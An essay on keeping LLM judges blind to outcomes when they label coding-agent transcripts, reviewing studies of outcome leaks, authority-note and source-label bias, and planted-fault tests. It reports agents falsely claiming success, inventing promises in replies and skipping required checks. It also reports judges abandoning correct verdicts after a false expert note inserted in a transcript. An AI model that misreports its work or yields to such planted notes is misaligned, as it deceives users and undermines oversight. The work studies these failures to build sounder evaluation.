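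### One question or many

Bhandari and colleagues took 13 of their 28 rubrics from earlier work and wrote the other 15 themselves. The judge answers each set in a single call. It answers "yes" only if it finds specific evidence of the bad behaviour, so a "no" can mean either that the agent behaved well or that the judge found too little evidence to decide.

Several of the rubrics concern testing, and their flag rates differ widely on the same runs. In the baseline runs of Qwen3.6 on 36 hard tasks, the judge flagged 49% for insufficient testing, 68% for leaving requirements untested, 58% for tests that couldn't fail and 7% for trivial test inputs. A researcher could cite any of these numbers to claim that agents "test badly", but separate rubrics at least let readers see which kind of bad testing the researcher means.

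Dubois and colleagues list the number of questions a judge should answer at once as an open problem, though they cite earlier work suggesting that judges are more accurate when researchers break a complex criterion into simpler ones. But asking one question per call is expensive. Bhandari and colleagues judged 360 runs twice, which takes 1,440 calls with two sets of rubrics and would take 20,160 with one rubric per call. A reasonable compromise is to give the main question its own call, group the secondary ones, and check on a small sample whether grouping changes the labels.

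### What the judge should receive

For a study of whether testing predicts success, the fields could be handled as follows.

| Field | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | Keep, but mask any experimental condition | The judge needs to know what the fix was for |
| Tool calls and outputs | Keep, with leaks masked | They contain the evidence of testing |
| Visible reasoning | Keep only if all the models show it | Otherwise the judge has more evidence for some models than for others |
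| System message | Keep if it contains rules the rubric refers to | It may also reveal the model or the condition |
| Final reply | Replace with an end marker | It often claims success, and a claim is not a test |
| Score and success | Remove | They are the outcome |
| Grader messages | Remove | They usually state the outcome |
| Error field and stop reason | Remove | A run that hit a limit probably failed |
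| Message count, time and tokens | Remove | They often differ between passed and failed runs |
| Model and agent names | Remove, and mask them in the text | The judge may favour some models |
| Task ID and file name | Replace with a random run ID | They may reveal the difficulty, model or result |

In a study of false claims of success, the final reply would have to stay, because it is the main evidence.

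According to Meridian Labs' introductory documentation, *Inspect Scout*, the tool's function for turning messages into text drops system messages by default. This may hide an experimental condition from the judge without any extra work, but it may also remove the rule that the judge needs in order to tell whether the agent broke it.

The safest way to build the input is to start with nothing and add permitted fields. A researcher who starts with the full record and deletes the forbidden fields will miss any field she doesn't know about, such as a grader comment that a software update has added. In simplified code:

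```
judge_input = {
    "run_id":   random_id,
    "messages": [mask(m.kind, m.content)
                 for m in messages_before_final_reply]
}

outcomes[random_id] = {
    "task":    run.task_id,
    "model":   run.model,
    "success": run.success
}
```

The outcomes go into a separate file that the judge, the annotators and whoever is revising the rubric can't open. Each run's ID should be random, because IDs that follow the order of the original folder could reveal outcomes, for example if the first 200 runs all passed. For the same reason, each call to the judge should contain one run, and the runs should be in a shuffled order.

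### Finding and closing leaks

The messages in a transcript can still reveal the score after the score field is removed. If the environment lets an agent try again after a wrong answer, the tool outputs may include "incorrect" several times and then "correct". An agent's own tests may end with "18 passed". File paths can also leak information. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in the AgentHarm benchmark contained a path such as `/benchmark/`, which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. A folder named `failed_runs` would similarly reveal the outcome to a blind judge.

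Writing style is harder to hide, and a judge may recognise a model by its phrasing. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour text from models similar to themselves. Lim and Neo used one DeepSeek model to judge another and acknowledge that this may have affected their comparisons. Bhandari and colleagues' judge was a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was also one of their two selectors. If that judge favours the actions it would have picked itself, it will flag fewer problems in the runs where it was the selector. Removing model names won't fix this, but a second judge from another company would help to show whether it matters.

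Agents' claims are another clue to the outcome, but they are often misleading. Bhandari and colleagues didn't give their judge the test result, but they recognised that a successful run might look better just because the agent says at the end that it has solved the task. So they also compared runs with and without a selector among failed runs only. Failed K2-Horizon runs had on average 2.7 of the 28 bad behaviours with a selector and 3.9 without one, and failed Qwen3.6 runs had 6.8 with a selector and 8.9 without. They conclude that whether a run is correct doesn't bias their analysis.

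That conclusion is too strong, because failed runs don't all look like failures. Some end with the agent submitting a wrong answer, and others run out of time or context. Across all K2-Horizon runs, wrong submissions made up about 76% of failures without a selector and 90% with one choosing among eight actions. The failed runs with a selector may therefore have looked more successful. For Qwen3.6, though, the share fell from about 86% to 77% with a selector, and the judge still found fewer bad behaviours in those failed runs. So closing claims probably don't explain the whole improvement.

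Masking replaces a revealing passage with a neutral placeholder. For example, "18 passed" could become "[test result]", which still shows that the agent ran its tests. The placeholder has to be the same for passes and failures, or it will reveal the outcome. Masking also removes evidence. Under the rubric above, a test that crashes before reaching the changed code doesn't count, but a judge that sees only "[test result]" can't tell whether the test crashed. Having another model rewrite every message in a uniform style would hide more, but it could introduce mistakes, and the judge's quotations would no longer match the original transcript.

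Cutting the transcript before the result is simpler. Ending the price-parsing transcript after message 7 removes the agent's claim that the prices "now work" and keeps everything the judge needs to apply the rubric. Cutting it after message 6 would also hide the test output, but then the judge couldn't know whether the test ran. The cut has to follow the same rule in every run. If a researcher cuts successful runs just before the accepted answer and leaves failed runs at full length, the judge can infer the result from where the transcript ends. Even a consistent cut leaves clues, because a run that stops in the middle of an edit probably hit a limit.

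Lim and Neo insert a divider into the transcript instead of cutting it. Their judges read the original session for context but label only what the agent does after the divider. This keeps a judge from attributing an earlier agent's mistakes to the new agent. The judge still reads everything, so the divider wouldn't prevent an outcome leak.

A researcher can check how much information about the outcome leaks through by giving the prepared transcripts to a model and asking it to guess which runs passed. If half of 300 runs passed and the model guesses 240 correctly (80%), the transcripts clearly contain information about the outcome. If it guesses 165 correctly after masking (55%), the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 61%, which is compatible with random guessing, though a better guesser might still do better. The check takes one more model call per transcript, and the 300 runs should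 stay out of the final analysis because they were used to find leaks.

The accuracy of the guesses doesn't necessarily need to fall to 50%, however. If testing leads to success, a transcript that shows testing is also a clue that the run passed, and the only way to remove that clue is to remove the behaviour. It is more useful to have the model quote the passage behind each guess. The researcher can then mask statements of the outcome, such as "all hidden tests passed", and keep evidence of the agent's behaviour, such as its own test commands.

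A correct guess also does not show that the outcome affected the judge's label. Experiments that change what the judge is told can test for this effect directly.

### When the rubric contains the outcome

A rubric can have the outcome built into its definition, as Luo and colleagues' repair rate did. One of the rubrics that Bhandari and colleagues took from earlier work flags an agent that "Delivered incomplete or nonfunctional code," which is close to saying that the run failed. As a sanity check on their judge, they confirmed that successful runs had fewer flagged behaviours than failed ones. Rubrics like this one create some of that difference by definition, and a judge that guesses the outcome would pass the same check.

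Outcomes can also enter the rubric while researchers improve it. Dubois and colleagues mention tools such as GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt until the judge performs well enough on a set of examples. This is ordinary tuning if the examples carry human labels for testing, but if a researcher uses pass or fail as the target, the tool will search for the wording that best predicts success.

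In the price-parsing run, the agent tested its fix but still failed, so a judge that correctly answers "yes" would be wrong as a predictor of success. Someone revising the rubric to predict success better might count only tests with several inputs, then require the full test suite, then accept only runs whose last output contains no errors. Each revision would improve the prediction but make the rubric a less accurate measure of whether the agent tested its fix.

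Such a rubric is fine for prediction. A company might use it to decide which runs a person should inspect, and could measure its accuracy fairly on new runs. But the labels can't show that testing is related to success, even if they predict success very well on new runs, because the old outcomes shaped the rubric's definition of testing.

Researchers can do the same thing by hand without meaning to. Suppose testing has no relation to success, and a researcher tries 20 wordings and keeps the one that gives the largest gap. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of producing a significant gap by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Real wordings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Testing the chosen wording on fresh runs would reveal a lucky gap, but not a definition that has drifted towards measuring success.

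The best protection is to hide the outcomes from whoever revises the rubric. If every example of testing in the rubric comes from a successful run, the judge may learn to associate testing with success. To avoid this, a colleague who can see the outcomes could choose examples of both passed and failed runs, with and without testing in each case.

### Piloting, revising and freezing

Dubois and colleagues recommend trying the judge on a few transcripts first, and their example starts with ten and then adds ten more. The researcher looks for answers in the wrong format, quotations that don't match, and cases where the judge has misapplied a rule. Running the judge twice on the same transcripts shows whether its answers are stable. The researcher also checks the share of "yes" answers. If nearly every agent tests its fix, as in Luo and colleagues' data, the question may need to change before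 anyone pays for thousands of labels.

At this stage, researchers can easily end up revising the rubric in response to the validation sample, which then no longer provides an independent test of the judge. In their refusal example, Dubois and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 400 transcripts and report an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that the judge finds, and its maximum is 1.) Reviewing the results, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was impossible. They added this behavior to the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the judge with the validation sample again.

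The change sounds like an improvement, and the score was already too high to rise much. But those transcripts had now helped shape the rubric, so they could no longer be used to validate it. Meridian Labs also describes human labels as part of a feedback loop for developing a judge, which is a good use for them as long as the final accuracy figures come from other transcripts.

Once the pilot stops revealing problems, the researcher freezes everything that could change a label, including the rubric, the prompt, the list of permitted fields, the masking code, the model's settings and the rule for handling "cannot tell". She should record the exact version of the model, as Lim and Neo do by specifying the 31 July 2026 release of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Models can respond differently to the same rubric, so Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole setup after any change of model.

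To validate the judge, Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling from passed and failed runs, uncertain cases, and every answer the judge can give, including runs it didn't flag. They also recommend that annotators not know the judge's answers or what the researcher hopes to find. For a study of success, annotators must also be blind to the outcome and should work from the same masked transcripts as the judge.

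If the judge does well enough, it labels the remaining runs, and the researcher saves the labels in a file that nobody edits. She opens the outcomes file only after saving the labels, then joins the two files by run ID. If she finds a mistake in the rubric after seeing the outcomes, she can still correct it, but she should report the results from both versions and test the new one on runs whose outcomes she hasn't seen.

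## Experiments that change what the judge is told

A researcher can test whether a score changes a judge's labels by running the judge twice on the same transcript and including the score only the second time. The agent's behaviour is the same in both runs, so the correct label is too. If the labels differ more than they do between two runs without the score, the score caused the extra difference. Fischhoff's experiments used the same logic, but he needed different students for each version of the story, whereas a language model can reread a transcript with no memory of the first reading.

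### Telling the judge the verdict

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, using 1,255 transcripts of coding agents working on 158 tasks from seven Python projects. In each task, the agent received a project with a bug and had to write a test that would fail because of the bug and pass once the bug was fixed. The agent could run its test on the buggy code but never saw the fix.

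The researchers got the visible verdict by running each submitted test once on the buggy code, as any developer could. In 722 agent runs the test failed, as a test for a bug should. In 186 it ran without failing, in 232 it didn't run at all, and in 115 the agent submitted nothing.

They then ran a hidden check that required each test to pass with the real fix applied, pass again when rerun, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 tests (16.6%), all among the 722, met these conditions. Most of the tests that failed on the buggy code failed for a reason the fix didn't address.

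The judges rated the agent's work from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how well it reproduced the bug and how specific its test was. They were not asked to predict the outcome. Yan and colleagues averaged the five ratings and measured how well the average separated the 208 successful runs from the other 1,047.

Their measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the judge rated a randomly chosen successful run higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that rates at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that rates every success above every failure has an AUC of 1.

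The main judge, Qwen3-32B, rated all the transcripts under four conditions.

| What the judge received | AUC | Change from transcript only (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.728 | |
| Transcript and the real fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
| Transcript and the visible verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |
| Transcript with tool outputs hidden | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |

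Only the verdict made a clear difference. A smaller judge that reasoned before answering also improved when it knew the verdict, by 0.071.

The judge that knew the verdict looks like the better judge, but much of its advantage requires no insight into the agent's work. A test could succeed on the hidden check only if it had failed on the buggy code. So imagine a judge that gives a 5 to all 722 of those runs and a 1 to everything else. It would rank a successful run above 533 of the unsuccessful ones and tie it with the other 514:

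```
AUC = (533 + 514 / 2) / 1,047 = 0.75
```

This hypothetical judge has a higher AUC than the real blind judge without reading any transcripts. Someone choosing between judges by AUC alone would therefore tend to pick one that relies on the verdict.

### Showing the solution or hiding the evidence

Yan and colleagues expected the real fix to be the dangerous leak, because a judge could use it to work out whether the agent's test would pass. The small change in AUC is reassuring for anyone who gives judges a reference solution, but this judge may simply have been unable to use the fix. A stronger model might be able to, and the fix would then reveal the outcome almost as well as the score does.

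Reference answers can also mislead a judge. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges preferred the better of two responses. Seeing a reference answer raised the accuracy of one judge, DeepSeek-V3, by 4.7 percentage points. But when another model rewrote the weaker responses to exploit the reference, seeing it lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 1.7 points. In other tests, judges favoured responses that resembled the reference in format or method. A judge with a reference could therefore underrate an agent that fixes a bug in an unusual way, even if the agent tested the fix thoroughly.

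Hiding tool outputs may still make a judge do worse, since the interval for that result includes a loss of 0.07. On the 1,151 transcripts that two judges rated both with and without the outputs, the 14B judge (14 billion parameters) did 0.047 worse without them, while the 32B judge showed no clear change.

Yan and colleagues point out that a judge may also be relying on the agent's own account of its work if it does equally well without tool outputs. That would be a serious fault in a judge applying the `tested_fix` rubric, which counts a test only if its output appears in the transcript. An easy way to check is to hide the outputs and see whether the judge still answers "yes" as often, in which case it isn't following the rubric.

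### What a rating adds to the outcome and the cost

A team that runs agents already knows the visible verdict and what each run cost. Yan and colleagues therefore asked how much a judge's rating improves a prediction of the hidden result when the prediction already uses both. They call this the rating's incremental value:

```
incremental value = AUC(verdict, cost and rating) − AUC(verdict and cost)
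```

A statistical model fitted to six of the seven projects predicted the hidden results for the seventh, and this was repeated with each project left out in turn. Predictions based only on the verdict, the number of tokens, the number of turns and the time taken had an AUC of 0.826. Adding the 32B judge's blind ratings raised it to 0.876.

| Judge | AUC of ratings alone | Incremental value (95% confidence interval) |
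|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | +0.014 (−0.011 to +0.050) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | +0.020 (−0.014 to +0.060) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | +0.023 (−0.006 to +0.065) |
| Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 0.700 | +0.018 (−0.012 to +0.057) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | +0.050 (+0.013 to +0.095) |

The four smaller judges could tell good runs from bad ones to some degree, but most of what they picked up was already in the verdict and the cost. They may still add something beyond those two, because all four estimates are below 0.024, a gain the method reliably detected in a check with artificial ratings. When Yan and colleagues averaged three runs of the 14B judge, the gain was 0.021, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.001 to 0.044). The 32B judge added more than each of the smaller ones in direct comparisons, and Gemma-3-27B, a judge of similar size from another family, added 0.049.

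Telling the 32B judge the verdict raised the incremental value of its ratings only from 0.050 to 0.056. Almost all of the jump from 0.728 to 0.831 therefore came from information the team already had.

Yan and colleagues next added eight simple counts to the verdict and cost, including how many files the agent read, how many searches and test runs it made, and how long its submission was. The 32B judge's incremental value fell from 0.050 to 0.020, with an interval that just included zero (−0.001 to 0.048). They conclude that the counts provide most of the information the judge adds.

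Their figures don't support this. If the counts held the same information as the ratings, adding them alone should have raised the AUC from 0.826 towards the 0.876 reached with the ratings, but it rose only to 0.827. The judge's contribution shrank because adding the counts to the ratings lowered the AUC from 0.876 to 0.847. The model had few successes to learn from, so it may have used the extra variables to fit patterns that held only in some projects. Counts like these are easy to collect and worth recording, but the study doesn't show that they can replace a judge.

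The five qualities didn't predict success equally well. Ratings of specificity alone had an AUC of 0.753, while ratings of how well the agent recovered from problems had 0.517, barely better than chance. Yan and colleagues describe recovery as the only one of the five that isn't tied to the definition of the hidden result. So the blind ratings may predict success mainly because they measure something close to it.

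The study has other limits. All the judges were open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the agents were also small. The blind ratings added 0.110 on the weakest agent's transcripts but no more than 0.020 on those of the other two, where the interval included zero. Every task involved writing a test for a Python project, and 91% of the successes came from two projects. Nobody compared the ratings with human annotation, so the study can't show whether the blind or the informed ratings described the agents' work more accurately.

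### False notes about the outcome

The verdict in Yan and colleagues' experiment was true, so it can help a judge notice real problems, which a false verdict can't do. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges false information about whether an agent had succeeded and counted how many of the judges' correct verdicts became wrong. The judges could have checked the claim, because they could run code, query databases and inspect the files the agent had left behind.

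The researchers used about 980 transcripts from five datasets and four judges: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge decided three times whether the agent had completed its task, and the majority answer became its verdict. They then added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict, and asked the judge to decide three more times. The correct verdicts came from automatic checks.

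The false note led Opus 4.7 to reverse 287 of its 747 correct verdicts (38%). GPT-OSS-120B reversed 28%, Qwen3-235B 24% and Sonnet 4.6 11%. Rates were much higher for some combinations of judge and dataset. On database tasks, for example, Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of 47 correct verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 was also the agent in two of the datasets, so its low rate may partly reflect a preference for its own work. On the other three datasets, it reversed 55 of 264 correct verdicts (21%).

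One task was to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge checked the records and passed the run. With the note, it ran similar checks and found all 200 records in the database, but it failed the run and wrote that it deferred to the expert. Brown and colleagues had three language models compare the judge's reasoning with and without the note for a subset of such reversals. The models assigned 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' reversals to this pattern, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. The other two judges more often stopped checking early or invented a reason to change the verdict.

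In four of the five datasets, a note falsely claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than one falsely claiming success (61% versus 34% on the database tasks). If outcomes affect behaviour labels in the same uneven way, telling a judge the true outcome of every run would introduce differential error by changing its labels more for failed runs than for passed ones.

A second experiment came closer to behaviour labelling. Sonnet 4.6 read 138 transcripts of failed runs and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each one contained. The researchers then added a note claiming that an expert had found every kind. The judge marked 77% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked when the note was in its instructions, and 43% when the note was in a message inserted at the end of the transcript. A claim inside the transcript can therefore change a judge's labels even if the researchers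 have removed all the metadata.

Brown and colleagues also tested ways to protect the judge from the note. The best was a single line saying that any earlier review might be wrong and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. It cut the share of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%. Making the judge cite evidence for every requirement only cut it to 16%. An instruction similar to the single line helped Fischhoff's students much less, but Brown and colleagues wrote theirs knowing exactly what kind of note it had to counter.

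They argue against hiding such notes from judges altogether, because a note can also correct a mistake. When Sonnet 4.6's first verdict was wrong, it switched to the right one 30% of the time after reading the note. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the note always contradicted the first verdict. Whenever that verdict was wrong, the note was right, so a judge could correct its mistake just by agreeing with the note. Across the four judges, only about a third of the corrections came from a new check. Their argument is reasonable for a judge that only has to decide whether an agent succeeded, but not for one whose labels a researcher will compare with success.

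### Labels that say who wrote the text

Model names and file names can also affect a judge, even though they don't state a result. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested how judges respond to labels that identify a text's source. Five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared 1,000 pairs of summaries, choosing one summary or calling a tie. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. Two people each compared 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

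In the blind condition, the summaries had no labels. In the "true" condition, labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older, non-LLM method. The researchers then swapped the labels, and finally replaced them with placebo badges that should have made no difference. The table shows how many times each judge chose summary 1 when prompted directly for a verdict.

| Judge | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
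|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels clearly changed the judges' choices. It is much less clear that the judges preferred text labelled as a language model's. If they did, swapping the labels should have moved their choices to summary 2, but all five still chose summary 1 more often than they had without labels. Tapwal and colleagues write in their main text that the flipped labels had almost no influence, but in their appendix that the influence was strong. It is safer to conclude that labels affected these judges' choices in ways that the content of the labels doesn't explain. The study has no confidence intervals, and the judges are small models by current standards.

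Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency didn't stop the labels from swaying them. With this prompt, they declared 710 to 840 ties when the pairs were blind, but only 76 to 215 when they saw the "true" labels. A stricter prompt made the judge write down quoted evidence first and score the summaries only from those notes. With that prompt, the number of ties stayed above 800 in every condition. This doesn't show that the strict prompt would still detect a real difference in quality, because a judge that always answered "tie" would be even steadier on these pairs.

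*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used a cleaner design. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers labelled the two texts in each pair with different sources or dates, then swapped the labels and repeated the comparison. If the labels had no effect, the judge would choose the first text equally often both times.

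GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and in 42% when the dates were swapped. Gemini's largest shift was on the stories, where it chose the first one 83% of the time when that story was labeled as written by a human and 61% when it was labeled as written by a language model. Several other shifts were only three to seven points, or three to seven verdicts in a set of 100 pairs, and could be chance.

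None of the judges' explanations mentioned the labels. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, much as Baron and Hershey's students denied using outcomes that had affected their ratings. Brown and colleagues' judge sometimes wrote that it was deferring to the expert, but researchers can't rely on that, so a score may have affected the judge's label even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

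### Measuring the effect on behaviour labels

None of these experiments gave a judge a narrow behavioural question, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last change, and varied only the outcome. Yan and colleagues came closest, but their judges rated quality, which leaves more room for opinion. The effect of knowing the outcome could be much smaller under a rubric like `tested_fix`. A researcher can test this with her own judge and a few hundred transcripts.

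She could have the judge label 300 transcripts four times: twice blind, once with a line saying that the run passed, and once with a line saying that it failed. Every transcript gets both lines, so one of them is always false. The two blind labels show how often the judge's answer changes when the prompt stays the same. Suppose the blind labels differ on 12 transcripts, and the labels with the "passed" and "failed" lines differ on 45. In 38 of those 45, the judge answers "yes" with the "passed" line and "no" with the "failed" line. In the other seven it does the opposite. Telling the judge that a run passed, rather than failed, then raises the share of "yes" answers by (38 − 7) / 300, or about 10 percentage points.

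She should report both the 45 changes and the 10-point shift, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If 23 labels had changed one way and 22 the other, the shift would have been close to zero even though the line had affected just as many labels. Similarly, in Brown and colleagues' main experiment, the expert's note changed 159 of Sonnet 4.6's 978 verdicts, but the judge's accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 75.1% because 81 verdicts became correct and 78 became wrong.

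If the outcome line doesn't change the labels in either direction, that is good evidence that the judge doesn't use outcomes stated in that way, but the labels may still be wrong. Without any note, Brown and colleagues' four judges were wrong about 24% to 30% of the transcripts, even though they could inspect the agents' work. Tapwal and colleagues' judges did far worse in the blind condition. When the prompt asked directly for a verdict, they called no pair a tie, although the two human annotators had called more than 90% of the pairs they labeled ties.

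Running the blind judge again wouldn't have revealed these errors, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. To find them, a researcher needs transcripts whose correct labels she already knows, either because people labelled them or because she planted the fault herself.

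## Tests with planted faults

In the price-parsing run, the agent tested its fix in messages 6 and 7. If a researcher deletes those messages, the correct answer under the `tested_fix` rubric changes from "yes" to "no". She doesn't need annotators to label the shortened transcript, because she knows what she removed. The outcome stays the same, since the agent submitted the same faulty code.

For about half a century, software engineers have put known bugs into programs to see whether the tests catch them, a practice called mutation testing. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) calls the equivalent for judges "gold-labelling by degradation" and lists nine ways to damage an agent transcript, such as removing a step or inserting a call to a made-up tool.

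The label's accuracy depends on what the original transcript contains. For example, if the agent ran another test later in the run, deleting the first one wouldn't change the answer. A person or a program therefore has to check each original.

### Counting flags on the originals

A judge that flags every transcript will catch every planted fault. To expose this habit, the researcher also gives the judge each unaltered original, in a separate call, and compares the two rates:

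```
paired discrimination = share of altered runs flagged
                        − share of their originals flagged
```

Suppose the judge flags 45 of 50 altered runs and 20 of the 50 originals. It catches 90% of the faults, but its paired discrimination is only 0.50.

The first share is the judge's sensitivity to the planted faults, and the second is one minus its specificity. Paired discrimination therefore equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A true gap between passed and failed runs is shrunk by the same multiplier if the judge's error rates are the same for real faults as for planted ones, and the same in passed and failed runs.

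### A scripted support desk

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk that handles refund requests. The procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, either refund the authorised amount or escalate the case, and then reply. A fixed script played the agent and produced 100 correct runs. A program then created 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the tool calls so that the later outputs matched the change. The refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, so a run can break the procedure and still end in the right refund.

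Two judges used the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, and both had the written procedure. One read only the customer's request and the final reply, while the other read every step and had instructions to check each one. The table gives their results on 50 faults of each type. Paired discrimination covers the 251 faults for which the judges also read the original transcript.

| Planted fault | Reply changed? | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: flagged | Step-checking judge: paired discrimination |
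|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Skips the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops early | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

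For the first four faults, the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run as for its original, so it couldn't have detected anything. It appears to be better at catching skipped checks than wrong lookups only because of where the program could plant each fault. An agent can skip the check before a refund only if a refund is due, and this judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer order. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of runs with the same four fault types. Its paired discrimination was zero in both tests.

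The step-checking judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. In 125 of the 200, the customer still got the correct result, so the judge can't have found those faults by working out that the run had failed. A study of how behaviour relates to success needs a judge that can detect faults in runs that succeed.

A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, received the same step-checking instructions and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. It caught 99% of the faults and had an F1 score of 0.85, about what a judge would get by flagging every run, since three-quarters were faulty. Its paired discrimination was −0.01, so its yes-or-no answers were useless for telling faulty runs from clean ones. It may still have some ability to locate faults, since it named the right step for 222 of the 297 it flagged.

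### Promises nobody checked

The step-checking judge did badly on invented promises, even though the procedure required agents to assert only what the tool outputs support. In one run, the reply ended with a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though nothing else in the transcript mentioned a subscription. The judge approved all six steps and called the run correct with a stated confidence of 0.92.

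Mohammadi used four invented sentences across the 50 runs. The judge caught the promise of a voucher in all eight runs that contained it, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. The 50 runs were closer to four test cases than to 50, and a researcher who had planted only the voucher would have thought the judge was perfect. Taking the majority of three answers didn't help, because none of the three flagged the run for 32 of the 42 faults that the majority missed. A separate question about the claims in the reply might work better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

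The wording of the question also affected how well the judge detected the other faults. In a later experiment, the judge saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. Its paired discrimination on the faults that left the reply unchanged was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it had to check each step. It still caught every skipped check and every wrong refund, but only 6 of the 50 wrong lookups. When the judge saw only the reply, it scored about zero under either instruction.

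### Withhold the verdict, keep the evidence

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows that removing more than the score from a judge's input can make its judgments worse. Ghafouri planted 416 errors, including a tenfold dose, the wrong patient and a missing laboratory check, in copies of 193 correct runs in a simulated health-record system. Agents had produced 137 of these runs, and the other 56 were scripted. Six open-weight judges examined the runs step by step. Each row of the table adds something to the input in the row above, and the figures are averages across the judges.

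| What the judge received | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Tool calls added | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Tool outputs added | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Agent's reasoning added | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Tool outputs made a large difference in Ghafouri's test, whereas hiding them from Yan and colleagues' main judge had no clear effect. One likely reason is that Yan and colleagues' judges rated general quality, while Ghafouri's had to check particular facts, such as whether a reported laboratory value matched the record. Showing the judge the agent's reasoning made misreported values harder to catch, lowering paired discrimination on them by 0.18.

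Of the planted faults, the missing laboratory check is the most similar to a missing test. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs with this fault. Judges given the full transcript flagged 95% of them on average, but their paired discrimination on this fault was no higher than 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the original runs, in which the agent had done the check.

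In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested judges with and without the material that an answer had to respect. They call a judge without this material "blind", which is different from outcome-blind. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to say. A judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong with it in any of three attempts. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

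Kumar and colleagues also tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where chance is 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Every judge without the document scored far below the worst judge with it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much per token as the cheapest.

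Judges also need the requirements. In another experiment, a judge was given a user's request but not the rules about format and length, as if those were in a hidden system message. When a model revised its answers using the judge's feedback, the share of rules it satisfied fell by eight points. When the model was told to revise but given no feedback, the share rose by about six points. A researcher who lets a tool drop system messages could leave her own judge without the rules too.

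These experiments used single answers, and the one with hidden rules was exploratory. But together with Ghafouri's results, they support withholding the verdict on a run from the judge while keeping the evidence in the transcript. In the price-parsing run, the judge would see the output of the agent's own test but not the result of the hidden test. In the support-desk run, the judge needs the eligibility check's output to tell whether a refund was too large, even though that output may also reveal that the run failed.

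Reference answers don't always help a judge. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a news article and a good human summary of it, the judge wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences in other summaries, compared with 31% when it had only the article. It seems to have treated the human summary as the standard for all the others. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

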